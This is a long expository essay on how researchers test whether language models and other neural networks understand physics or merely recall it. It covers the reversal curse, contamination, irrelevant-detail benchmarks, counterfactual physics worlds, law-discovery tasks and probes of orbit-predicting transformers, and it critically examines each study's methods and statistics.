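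The researchers trained small models from scratch on all the biographies. They then trained the models on questions and answers about half of the people, so that the models learned what a question about a birthplace or an employer looks like. Finally, they tested the models on the same questions about the other half. The training data included these people's biographies but no questions about them.

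The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text before a detail, they correctly predicted the start of that detail more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. They did best on dates of birth, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, but still got only 33 per cent right. Using a larger model and showing it every biography 1,350 times did not solve the problem.

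Changing the training text did, as the table shows.

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One biography in the usual order | 9.7% |
| One biography with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, usual order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

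Allen-Zhu and Li explained these results with probes, which are simple classifiers used to read a particular detail from a model's internal state partway through a text. In the model that had seen one biography per person, a probe for the employer did no better than guessing from just after the person's name until the words immediately before the employer, where it became almost perfect. The model had linked "Meta" to everything that came before it in Anya's biography, including the date of birth and the university, rather than to her name alone, so a question that gives only her name is the wrong cue. In the model that had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probes could read all six details as soon as the name appeared.

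Feynman saw something similar at the engineering school, where students knew a dictated sentence in only one form. The experiment also shows that a model can acquire a more general habit, because when only some of the people had varied biographies, the model answered better about the rest too. Allen-Zhu and Li think commercial models can answer questions about Abraham Lincoln because the web describes his life in many different ways. If so, these models should have the most trouble with facts that few people write about.

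### Recall in larger models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model, without that context, answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the article's order (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (who first played at the Boardwalk?).

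The leading models had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but, without time to reason, failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent. When they could reason first, the figure fell to 11 or 12 per cent. Part of the difference between stored and known comes from the scoring. A model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but all four for it to count as known. If a model passed every test independently with probability 0.93, 1 − 0.07² = 99.5 per cent of facts would count as stored and only 0.93⁴ = 75 per cent as known, even though all the questions were equally hard. Questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the real distortion is smaller, but the comparison still overstates the problem.

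The comparison between the two directions doesn't have this flaw. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the article's order and 74 per cent when it was reversed. Reasoning reduced the gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could recognise answers they had failed to produce. A page's popularity mattered more than the question's direction. Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6 per cent of stored facts from the most-visited pages and 63.3 per cent from the least-visited, as one would expect from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Rewording the questions made no detectable difference.

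The reversal curse is therefore much milder in recent large models than the 2023 figures suggest, at least for facts in Wikipedia. The term also describes these models poorly, because they often have the answer they fail to give. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tested this directly on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by taking questions it had answered wrongly and giving it the first word, or piece of a word, of the right answer. With this hint, the model correctly answered about 60 per cent of the questions that it could also solve by reasoning at length, but only 27 per cent of the others. Some of these successes must be guesses, because the start of a name rules out most other names, but guessing doesn't easily explain why the hint worked about twice as often on questions that the model could also solve by reasoning.

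### Checking whether a model has seen the question

Contamination makes all these results harder to interpret outside the laboratory. A search like West's for the Force Concept Inventory can miss reworded copies of a question, even when a model's developers have published all the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li give the example of a question about Lincoln's birthplace. Even if every copy were removed, the text might still contain "Which city did Abraham Lincoln grow up in?", a French version or an ungrammatical one.

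A tester can also give the model the first half of a question and see whether it completes the rest word for word. If it does, it has almost certainly seen the question, though a model that fails this test may still have learned the answer. Writing new questions avoids the problem until somebody publishes them, but a lower score on them may only mean that they are harder. Researchers who want questions of similar difficulty therefore often take old ones and change details that shouldn't matter.

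*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of this kind. It starts from GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates and made 50 new versions of each with other names and numbers. They also made versions with an added clause that has no bearing on the answer. An invented problem shows the method:

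- **Original:** Rosa bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. How many rolls are left? (4 × 12 − 30 = 18.)
- **New name and numbers:** Malik bakes 7 trays of 26 rolls and sells 95. How many rolls are left? (7 × 26 − 95 = 87.)
- **Irrelevant clause:** Rosa bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30. Six of the rolls are a little smaller than the others. How many rolls are left? (Still 18.)

A model that had memorised the answer would answer 18 to Malik's problem. One that had learned to multiply and then subtract would get it right, so changing the numbers can reveal that a model has memorised an answer, but not that it has memorised a procedure. Mazur's students would have passed such a test on circuits. The irrelevant clause is a harder test because a model that tries to use every number in the problem will subtract the six small rolls and answer 12.

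Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models and found that scores tended to fall when the names and numbers in a problem changed. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, by up to 65 per cent. They concluded that the models of the time were not really reasoning.

The first of these findings has not held up well. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They noticed that the new problems tended to contain larger numbers, which contradicts the original study. When they allowed for this, the effect disappeared in four of the eight. A model that gets 7 × 26 wrong but 4 × 12 right is weak at arithmetic, and it may have understood both problems equally well. There were only two models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than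 patterns learned in training.

The other twelve models may still have been affected. With only 100 original problems, a score of 85 per cent has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect. Comparing each new version with its own original helps only somewhat. The fact that so many models declined together isn't very strong evidence of a real drop either, because they all faced the same 100 originals with the same smaller numbers.

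Długosz and colleagues left out the irrelevant clauses, OpenAI's models and anything newer than the original study. Their analysis therefore does not explain the large drops reported in 2024, but those drops occurred in models that are now at least two years old. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 showed no rewording effect, which is some reassurance about current models, though that result concerns facts and not calculations.

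### Irrelevant details in physics problems

Testers can disagree about whether a detail is irrelevant. If six of Rosa's rolls were slightly burnt, a sensible reader might suppose she threw them away. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, avoided such disputes by using physics problems and having a computer algebra program certify that the detail could not affect the answer. Their benchmark, DECOY, has 155 families of four problems that differ only in that detail.

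In one family of problems, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second, which is ½ × 2 × 6² = 36 joules. The problem also gives the laboratory's floor area as 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model from 2024, answered 36 joules every time, but the probability it gave to that answer was 2.8 times lower with the largest floor than with the smallest.

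Mishra and colleagues measured this for every family with

S = max [ln p(correct answer | base version) − ln p(correct answer | other version)]

where the maximum is over the three other versions. They called a family sensitive if S was at least 0.5, which means that the probability fell by a factor of at least e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Qwen was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main analysis. Llama-3.1-8B was sensitive on 32 of them, and only 25 were the same, so the effect depends on the model as well as the problem.

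The biggest shifts came when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In a problem whose answer was a force of 18 newtons, setting a wall's temperature to 18 degrees cut the probability Qwen gave the right answer to a tenth. Temperature and force are different quantities, so the model was apparently reacting to the numeral. The effect was confined to near matches, and across all the problems with a distractor in the same units as the answer, closeness and sensitivity had almost no linear relation.

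A shift in probability is not always important. Another family asks for the torque of a 20-newton force on a 0.4-metre lever at an angle of 60 degrees, which is

0.4 × 20 × sin 60° ≈ 6.93 newton-metres

and mentions the torque of a separate machine. Qwen's answers to the four versions were 13.86, 6.84, 8 and 8, all wrong. (It gets 8 if it forgets the sine.) The family counts as highly sensitive because the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of more than 20,000 when the other machine's torque was 6.9. But that probability was already less than one in a billion billion. The researchers scored the exact text "6.928 N*m", while Qwen wrote its units as "N.m", so formatting probably accounts for some of this tiny figure. Here the wrong answers reveal much more than S does.

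The kinetic-energy family is more interesting because an ordinary test would have found nothing. The floor area influenced the model's calculation, but too weakly to change the answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) distinguishes this kind of hidden instability from plain failure. In Qwen, the influence seems to come from four attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. When Mishra and colleagues switched them off, confidence on 20 strongly affected families rose by more than it had dropped, and accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed. The same method did not work reliably in the other two models.

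All three models were small or old by the standards of late 2026. The third, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, was sensitive on 27.1 per cent of the families, but the researchers did not confirm that it was reasoning at the point where they measured it. They also did not test people. An ideal solver would have S = 0, but a tired student might also hesitate on seeing "6.9" beside a calculation that comes to 6.93.

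### Gravity in coloured squares

Removing the words changes the cue more radically. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduced PHYSICO, a test of 52 school-level concepts such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light. In the verbal part, models read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name blanked out and choose the name from four options. GPT-3.5 scored 97.3 per cent and GPT-4 scored 95.0. Neither model made factual errors when asked to describe the concepts.

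The other part shows the models three pairs of grids of coloured squares, each pair with a before and an after. A block near the top of the first grid might be at the bottom of the second, as if it had fallen. The models must again choose the concept from four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The main set of these questions was drawn specially for the test and split into two halves, on which people scored 92.0 and 89.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 had the best model score on the first half, 53.0 per cent, and o3-mini had the best on the second, 46.5 per cent. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing.

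This gap of about 40 points could come from misreading the grids rather than misunderstanding the physics. To check, the researchers had GPT-4o describe 60 pairs of grids, and it got the colours, shapes and positions right in 86.7 per cent of them. If its mistakes are independent and one misread pair ruins a whole question, it would read all three pairs in a question correctly 0.867³ ≈ 65 per cent of the time. If it then understood everything it read and guessed on the other questions, it would score about 74 per cent. It actually scored 52.3 and 45.2 per cent on the two halves, so misreading the grids cannot explain the whole shortfall, even on these pessimistic assumptions.

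The models may instead have struggled with the conventions of the grids. To see gravity in a square that moves down a grid, one has to take the bottom of the grid as the ground and the square as an object. People learn such conventions from years of textbook diagrams and video games, and a physicist blind from birth might not know them. The researchers concluded that the difficulty was in the physics because extra training on grids did not help the models. But they gave this training only to two small open models, and GPT-4 got just a few worked examples.

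DeepSeek-R1's results are another reason for caution. It scored only 29.5 per cent on the second half of the main set but 55.0 per cent on a different set that the researchers took from existing grid puzzles. It tended to look for an exact rule for turning each first grid into its partner. The puzzles have such rules, while most of the specially drawn grids only illustrate an idea. On the puzzles it scored only about 23 points below people, partly because people themselves scored just 77.8 per cent. In a sample, people rejected all four options about one time in ten.

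PHYSICO shows that a model's correct verbal definition is weak evidence that it will recognise a drawing of the same thing. The test copies Feynman's less directly than it appears to, because he pointed at the real bay rather than a diagram of one. GPT-4o and its predecessor were nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the grids with photographs from the web. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the 40-point gap does not measure how current models perform.

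### When training has covered the variants

If a model answers a question correctly but fails the same question with a different cue, its first success depended on the cue. This inference holds if the two questions are equivalent and the model can read both. Correct answers to both are harder to interpret, because developers can train a model on many versions of a question until all of them are familiar. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend doing this by rewriting important texts in different words and orders before training.

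In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. But in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked inside models that had been trained to overcome the reversal curse and found little sign of a single fact that the model could use in either direction. The evidence fitted two separate entries, one for each direction. In Feynman's comparison, the training had added "sun reflecting on bay" to the index.

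That may be only weak evidence against understanding. Many people probably store 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 separately, and we don't conclude that they don't understand multiplication. They can also work out 7 × 8 by adding sevens, or notice that 54 must be wrong because it isn't a multiple of 7. Testers can ask models for similar extra work. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) gives models a list of logical conditions in six different wordings and asks whether all of them can be true together. A model could score well by usually answering yes, so it must also supply true and false values that meet every condition, which the researchers can check.

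## Changing the laws so that recall gives the wrong answer

Rewording a question or adding an irrelevant detail leaves the textbook law true, so a model that has memorised the law still has an advantage. Testers can remove that advantage by changing the law. If a question describes a world where gravity weakens with distance more slowly than in ours, recalling Newton's inverse-square law gives the wrong answer, so the model has to work from the new rule. A set of invented or abandoned laws used this way is called counterfactual physics. Testers can also learn from wrong answers by calculating beforehand what the real law would give and checking whether the model gave that.

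Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) made the general idea well known in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, mostly with tasks outside physics. They tested GPT-4 and other models on familiar tasks and on versions with altered rules. One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. A model that recites ordinary addition will answer 81 for 46 + 35. The correct answer in base 9 is 82, because 6 + 5 makes eleven, which is one nine and two ones, so one writes 2 and carries 1, and then 4 + 3 + 1 = 8.

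The researchers also checked whether each model had understood the altered rule. For base 9, one can ask which number follows 18 (it is 20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks, but all the models did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the familiar ones. They mostly stayed above chance, so they had some of the general skill. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), which counts 11 such tasks, summarises the finding as showing that the models rely on narrow procedures that do not transfer easily. Practice may explain part of the drop, because a person who has added in base 10 since childhood would also make more mistakes in base 9.

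### A world where force sets speed

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, applied the idea to whole systems of physics. In the first of three worlds, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration, so F = ma becomes F = mv. The table compares the two laws for a 2-kilogram block on a frictionless track with a steady push of 6 units. (In the invented world, a push of 1 unit moves 1 kilogram at 1 metre per second.)

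| | Newton, F = ma | Invented world, F = mv |
|---|---|---|
| Speed during the push | Grows by 3 m/s every second | 3 m/s throughout |
| Distance after 4 seconds | 24 m | 12 m |
| Distance after 8 seconds | 96 m | 24 m |
| Push ends after 4 seconds | Block glides on at 12 m/s | Block stops at once |
| Time for a 4-kilogram block to cover the same distance | 1.41 times as long | Twice as long |

The models read 12 observations in everyday language and never saw the equation. According to these observations, for instance, a block halts the instant the pull ends, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and a boulder and a pebble fall side by side at a steady pace. While working out the rules, the models could not use words such as "acceleration", "inertia" or "friction", even to say that the concepts did not apply. Feynman's proposal that pupils explain a lesson without its new word has a similar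 purpose.

Each trial had four stages. The model inferred rules from the observations (induction), rewrote them so that somebody else could apply them (formulation), predicted what would happen in five new situations (prediction), and looked for errors in its own work (review). Each stage ran in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier answers and any new questions. Two AI judges marked the work, and a human auditor settled their disagreements. To pass a trial, a model had to pass induction, formulation and every prediction. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to be limited in number, free of repetition, traceable to the observations and linked to one another.

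Zhang ran five trials per model in each world, with these passes:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force proportional to velocity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Everything decays by 1% a second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The models handled the strange physics better than the first row suggests. GPT-5.5 had the right rules and predictions in all five trials and failed three only because its rules were badly organised. If good organisation were not required, 9 of the 15 trials would pass. A physicist who wrote a repetitive list of laws would still understand them, and how well the models organise their rules depends heavily on the instructions. According to Zhang's public repository for the project, *PhysLit*, adding one paragraph that asked for the smallest linked set of rules raised the passes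 in this world from 1 to 6. The repository also records that, before the first trials, Zhang wrongly predicted that the models would fail at induction here.

Claude inferred the right rules every time, but in two trials it lost or distorted one when rewriting them. Gemini failed the induction stage in four trials out of five, which Zhang attributes to its bringing back F = ma. That explanation fits badly with Gemini's predictions, which were all correct in three of those four trials. Across all three models, none of the 45 numerical predictions went in the wrong direction or used the Newtonian ratio. A model working from F = ma would have predicted that a block goes four times as far in twice the time. Gemini's rules may have contained Newtonian ideas alongside the correct ones, but a set of rules could also fail for using one banned word or omitting one of six required points.

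### Aristotle's physics

The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier bodies fall faster, a cart stops because nobody is pushing it any longer, and smoke rises because its natural place is up. The models' training data includes a great deal about this theory, nearly always in texts that explain why it is wrong. The models again got 12 observations and had to work out the rules without being told the theory's name.

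Some failures are plain errors. In two trials, Gemini predicted that an arrow would drop straight down on leaving the bow, although one of the observations is that it flies on for many paces. Others are about wording. Zhang marked Claude down for calling some bodies "denser", which uses the banned concept of density, and for promising not to assume that a feather falls just like an iron ball.

One item in the marking scheme undermines the purpose of the test. The models had to say what a feather would do in a chamber with no air. The required answer was that the situation is impossible, because Aristotle held that a vacuum cannot exist. In one trial Claude predicted that the feather would fall straight down, which counted as a failure. None of the 12 observations implies that a vacuum is impossible, so a model had to remember Aristotle to get the mark. The observations do include a pebble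 falling faster through air than through honey, and a model that reasoned from them alone might well expect a feather to fall faster still without air.

### A world where everything fades

In the third world, every directly measured quantity of an isolated system shrinks by 1 per cent a second. A swinging weight's range, a cup's absolute temperature, a top's rate of spin and the radius of an orbit all shrink at this rate, with no friction or other cause. Three of the ten observations have numbers from which the rate follows. One is that a spring's swing shrinks from 10 to 3.7 centimetres in 100 seconds, and

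(3.7 / 10)^(1/100) ≈ 0.99

Eight of the 15 inductions failed, most often because the model described the separate declines without stating that one rate covers them all. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Zhang found that in those 23 cases the model had usually fallen back on a relation from real physics, most often by treating energy as the quantity that decayed.

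Under the rule, a pendulum released at 10 degrees loses 1 per cent of its angle each second, so after 30 seconds it swings to 10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.4 degrees. For small swings, a real pendulum's energy is proportional to the square of its angle, so if the energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the angle would fall by only half a per cent and would still be 10 × 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 8.6 degrees. The observations rule this out because a cup's temperature and a spring's swing both fall by 1 per cent a second. Temperature is roughly proportional to heat energy, so if energy fell by 1 per cent a second, the cup would cool at that rate but the spring's swing would shrink at half of it. A model that used energy had therefore followed a textbook habit instead of a rule it could have inferred from the data. Mazur's students did something similar when they treated a battery as a source of constant current.

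The orbit question is less fair. A marble circles a heavy sphere at a radius of 1 metre, and the marking scheme gives its radius after a minute as 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55 metres. The repository reports that models calculated the radius from the marble's sideways speed, and that can be done sensibly. In a circular orbit under an inverse-square pull, v² = k/r, where k is the strength of the pull, and so

r = (rv)² / k

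Zhang states that gravity works normally in this world, and in another observation a sphere slows down with nothing touching its sides. If the marble's sideways motion also fades by 1 per cent a second, then rv falls by 1 per cent a second and the radius by about 2 per cent. After a minute the radius is 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 0.30 metres. The official answer is harder to reconcile with normal gravity. If radius and speed both shrank by 1 per cent a second, v²r would shrink by 3 per cent, but k = v²r is supposed to stay the same.

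The models answered the orbit question 15 times, so at least 8 of the 23 errors were on the questions about the pendulum, the cup of tea or the flywheel, where the rule is clear. The models therefore did sometimes fall back on real physics, but if some of the orbit answers were defensible, they did so in fewer than 23 of the 60 answers.

The zero in the table is also partly due to the pass mark, which requires all four numerical predictions in a trial to be right. A model that got each one right 62 per cent of the time, independently, would get all four right about 15 per cent of the time (0.62⁴), or about twice in 15 trials. One of Gemini's trials did pass the prediction stage, but it had failed induction and formulation.

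### The marking and the models' reviews

Each world had only 15 trials, so the totals are imprecise. If the trials are treated as independent, 6 passes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 16 to 68 per cent, and no passes out of 15 are compatible with a rate as high as 18 per cent. Comparisons between models rest on five trials each. Zhang accepts this and describes the results as patterns in these trials, not estimates for the models in general.

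The two judges, a Claude model and an OpenAI model, disagreed on 27 to 40 per cent of their verdicts in the first audited round of each world. Neither was consistently better. On disputed points about content, the human auditor sided with the OpenAI judge in 14 of 17 cases for Aristotle's physics, but with the Claude judge in 10 of 12 for the first world. In the decay world, 16 of the OpenAI judge's 18 disputed verdicts were based on banned words that were not in the answer, or on words that were not banned. Zhang was clearly right to bring in a human, but the auditor looked only at disagreements, so any mistake that both judges made is still in the results.

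The review stage does not clearly show that models are poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained an error of content, the model reported none. But it reviewed its rules, rewritten rules and predictions without the original observations, so it could not notice when a consistent set of rules contradicted those observations. It also did not have the marking scheme, so Claude could not have known that it was supposed to call the airless chamber impossible.

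### Whether people would slip back too

Zhang did not test people, which makes a model's failures harder to interpret than its successes. If a model predicts that a block will go twice as far in twice the time, in a world where the remembered law would give four times as far, it has used the new rule, regardless of how people would have done. But if trained physicists also appealed to energy when a pendulum's swings faded, the same mistake by a model would be little evidence of whether it understands physics.

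People do slip back in at least one setting, the first-year course, where Mazur found that students who have learned Newton's laws often still answer from everyday beliefs. These beliefs would make it hard to choose a human baseline. Many students think that a body moves only while something pushes it, which is true in Zhang's first world, so they could pass some of the items because of a misconception. A physicist would have to suppress years of training to give the same answers. A useful comparison would therefore test both beginners and physicists, under the same ban on technical words and the same all-or-nothing marking. Physicists with enough time and paper would probably do well in the first world. It is much less clear that five out of five would satisfy the judges in the third, especially on the orbit.

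### Finding a changed law by experiment

Zhang's study supplied the observations, whereas *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose their own experiments in simulated worlds. It contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, each with an altered law. One alteration makes gravity proportional to 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r². Doubling the distance then divides the force by 2.8 instead of 4, so one well-chosen measurement is enough to reject the memorised law. *NewtonBench* also hides some of the laws inside larger systems that involve other equations. GPT-5, the best model, found the right form of the law in 75.9 per cent of tasks overall but only 40.3 per cent in the benchmark's complex systems.

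In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that such tasks give too much away because they show the model which variables matter. Their 22 worlds have features such as invisible matter, extra dimensions and forces that reverse direction over time. In each of up to 16 rounds, the model places particles and receives slightly noisy records of how they move. It then submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the motion. To pass, it needs an accurate program and a score of at least nine out of ten for its explanation from another AI model. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4 per cent of worlds on a single attempt and half of them at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7 and 36.4 per cent respectively. Both ran at their default settings, which do not allow the longest reasoning.

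Two runs by Claude in the same world show how much the result depended on the choice of experiment. The force there alternated between attraction and repulsion. In one run, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated, took measurements over longer periods and found the law. In the other, it guessed early that the force was a simple attraction that falls off as 1/r. It then measured over shorter and shorter periods, in which the reversal could not show up, and submitted its guess after five of the 16 rounds allowed. Recall of real physics explains at most part of this failure, because Claude also made the common scientific mistake of running only experiments that could not contradict its theory.

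Newer models do better at recovering altered laws. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) took 118 published equations from current research and added or changed terms. A model scored 50 for finding only the published form and 100 for finding the complete new structure. GPT-5.5 averaged 58.3, Claude Opus 5.5 58.7 and GPT-6 72.5. The first two averages are not far above the 50 a model would score by finding only the published equations.

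Even so, the models did not simply recall those equations. When the researchers described only the variables and asked for the formula, Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 44.1 per cent of the equations, the most of the 14 models. At 50 points each, these would contribute about 22 points to its average score, so much of the rest of that score probably came from its experiments.

All these models had been told to look for a law. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) put twelve models in simulated scenes with an altered law and gave them no research task and no hint that anything was unusual. They could freely move objects and build tools. Only one made any discoveries.

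Judging what a model has found can be as hard as finding it. In one of the worlds that Wiemann and colleagues built, the open Chinese model Qwen3.5 submitted an ordinary inverse-square law. Its predictions were almost perfect, but the AI judge gave its explanation only five marks out of ten because Qwen had not identified the unusual equation that produced the force, called a fractional Laplacian. Qwen had very probably found the correct force, although its answer looks like a memorised law that happened to fit. In a two-dimensional world like this one, a fractional Laplacian with exponent ½ produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a strength of 1/2π ≈ 0.159, and Qwen estimated the strength at 0.16.

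## Predicting correctly without having the law

People can make accurate predictions without knowing the underlying law. In *Seeking New Laws* (Feynman, 1964), a lecture later printed in his book *The Character of Physical Law*, Feynman imagined a conversation between a Mayan astronomer and his student. The Maya could predict eclipses and the positions of Venus very precisely by counting days and adding and subtracting, without discussing what the Moon was. The student suggests that the objects in the sky may be balls of rock going round, and that people could use this idea to calculate how they move. The astronomer asks how accurately the idea predicts eclipses. The student hasn't developed it that far, so the astronomer tells him to forget it because the arithmetic gives better predictions.

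The arithmetic really was good. The eclipse table in the Dresden Codex, a surviving Maya book, uses a cycle of 405 lunar months in 11,960 days. This makes the average month

11,960 / 405 ≈ 29.5309 days

which is only about 24 seconds too long. But the table gives no reason why the Moon is always full when it goes dark. The student's rocks do: the Earth's shadow points away from the Sun, so the Moon can enter it only when it is opposite the Sun, and then we see its whole lit face.

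Feynman thought that a way of picturing a law mattered mainly because it helps a physicist guess consequences quickly and think of new laws. If two theories had the same consequences, physicists could not tell them apart by experiment, but he would still keep both in mind because each might suggest different changes. He also thought that science had to make claims about experiments nobody had done yet. Newton's law of gravitation explained the motion of the planets, and physicists then tried it on the Moon and on galaxies.

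Unlike the polaroid class, which could state a law but couldn't use it to make a prediction, the astronomer predicts well without a law. A tester who asked only about eclipses might rank him above the student. To find out what he lacks, the tester has to ask for something his arithmetic wasn't designed to produce.

### A network trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tried this with a neural network. They simulated 10 million solar systems, recording the positions of the planets at intervals of a week or six months, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. It predicted very well, even for solar systems it had not seen. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. When predicting 100 steps ahead,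 its error was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The researchers then asked for forces. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For the eight planets of our own solar system, the researchers gave the network the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded positions, trained it further on these, and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. A much simpler method, which looked up the two most similar cases by true position, velocity and mass, predicted the forces well from the same amount of data.

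In a larger test, they trained the network on 10,000 simulated solar systems to predict only the strength of the force. They took five random samples of its predictions, which they called galaxies, and had a program search for a formula to fit each sample. The table leaves out constant factors.

| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
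| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it makes up a different law for each sample. I think this reads too much into the formulas. All five describe the predictions of a single network, and they look like a search program's attempts to fit scattered points. If m₁ is the planet's mass, it is at most 0.001 solar masses in these simulations, so the formula for Galaxy 2 gives practically the same value, cos(1) ≈ 0.54, for every planet. In the formula for Galaxy 4, 1/m₁ is at least 1,000, so a tiny change in mass can move the sine from −1 to 1. The table is good evidence that the predictions followed no simple law, but it doesn't show that the network used five different laws.

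The larger test also has a problem with mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to accelerate, and the two effects cancel, so a small planet's orbit doesn't reveal its mass. Without the mass, nobody can calculate the force. The researchers tried to solve this by including two true forces from every test system in the training data. Somebody who knew Newton's law would need only one, since Fr² stays constant along an orbit. But the network had to memorise a separate constant for each system, whereas the simpler method received the masses directly. The test on our own solar system is better evidence because the researchers avoided this problem by scaling the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1.

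### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one of many quantities that depend on where the planets are, how they are moving and how heavy they are. Physicists call this information the state of the system. A network that had organised its knowledge around the state should find any simple function of it easy to learn. Vafa and colleagues tested this with what they call an inductive-bias probe. (A learner's inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make when a few examples leave many answers open.) The procedure is as follows:

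1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, such as a random weighted sum of its parts.
2. Calculate it for 100 orbits and train a copy of the network on these examples.
3. Have the copy predict the quantity for orbits that were not among the 100.
4. Repeat this with 100 invented quantities, starting from a fresh copy each time.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states received similar predictions, and orbits in different states different ones.

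The researchers compared two orbits by taking the difference between each copy's predictions for them, squaring it and averaging over all the copies. If three copies predict 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 for one orbit and 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 for another, the average is (0 + 0.01 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.003, so the network treats the orbits as nearly the same. If the copies had predicted 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 for the second orbit, the average would be about 0.38. The real network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

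MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* explains a simpler version with a frog on a row of lily pads. The frog calls out whether it jumped left, jumped right or stayed put, and a network learns to predict the calls. Many series of calls lead to the same pad. With five pads, all the trained networks predicted only possible calls. But the transformer scored only 0.48, on a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), for treating series that end on the same pad alike. An older type of network scored 0.78.

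The researchers found a likely reason when they tested the board game Othello, where different positions can allow the same legal moves. Networks trained to predict legal moves tended to treat such positions alike. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned what its training rewarded, much as the engineering students in Brazil had learned what would be in the exam.

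Even so, the networks had learned a good deal about the board. With further training, the Othello transformer correctly identified which colour had more pieces 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a transformer that had never learned the game. A network with a low score on the probe may therefore have learned more than a list of moves.

### Language models on the same task

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small version of the force test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun at the origin, with the true force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. They did not tell the models that the values were forces.

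A solver who guesses that they are can do this with a calculator. In the researchers' printed example, the value is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ at the point (−26.06, −7.01), where r² ≈ 728.3. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), r² ≈ 656.5, so Newton's law predicts

2.908 × 10⁻⁵ × 728.3 / 656.5 ≈ 3.23 × 10⁻⁵

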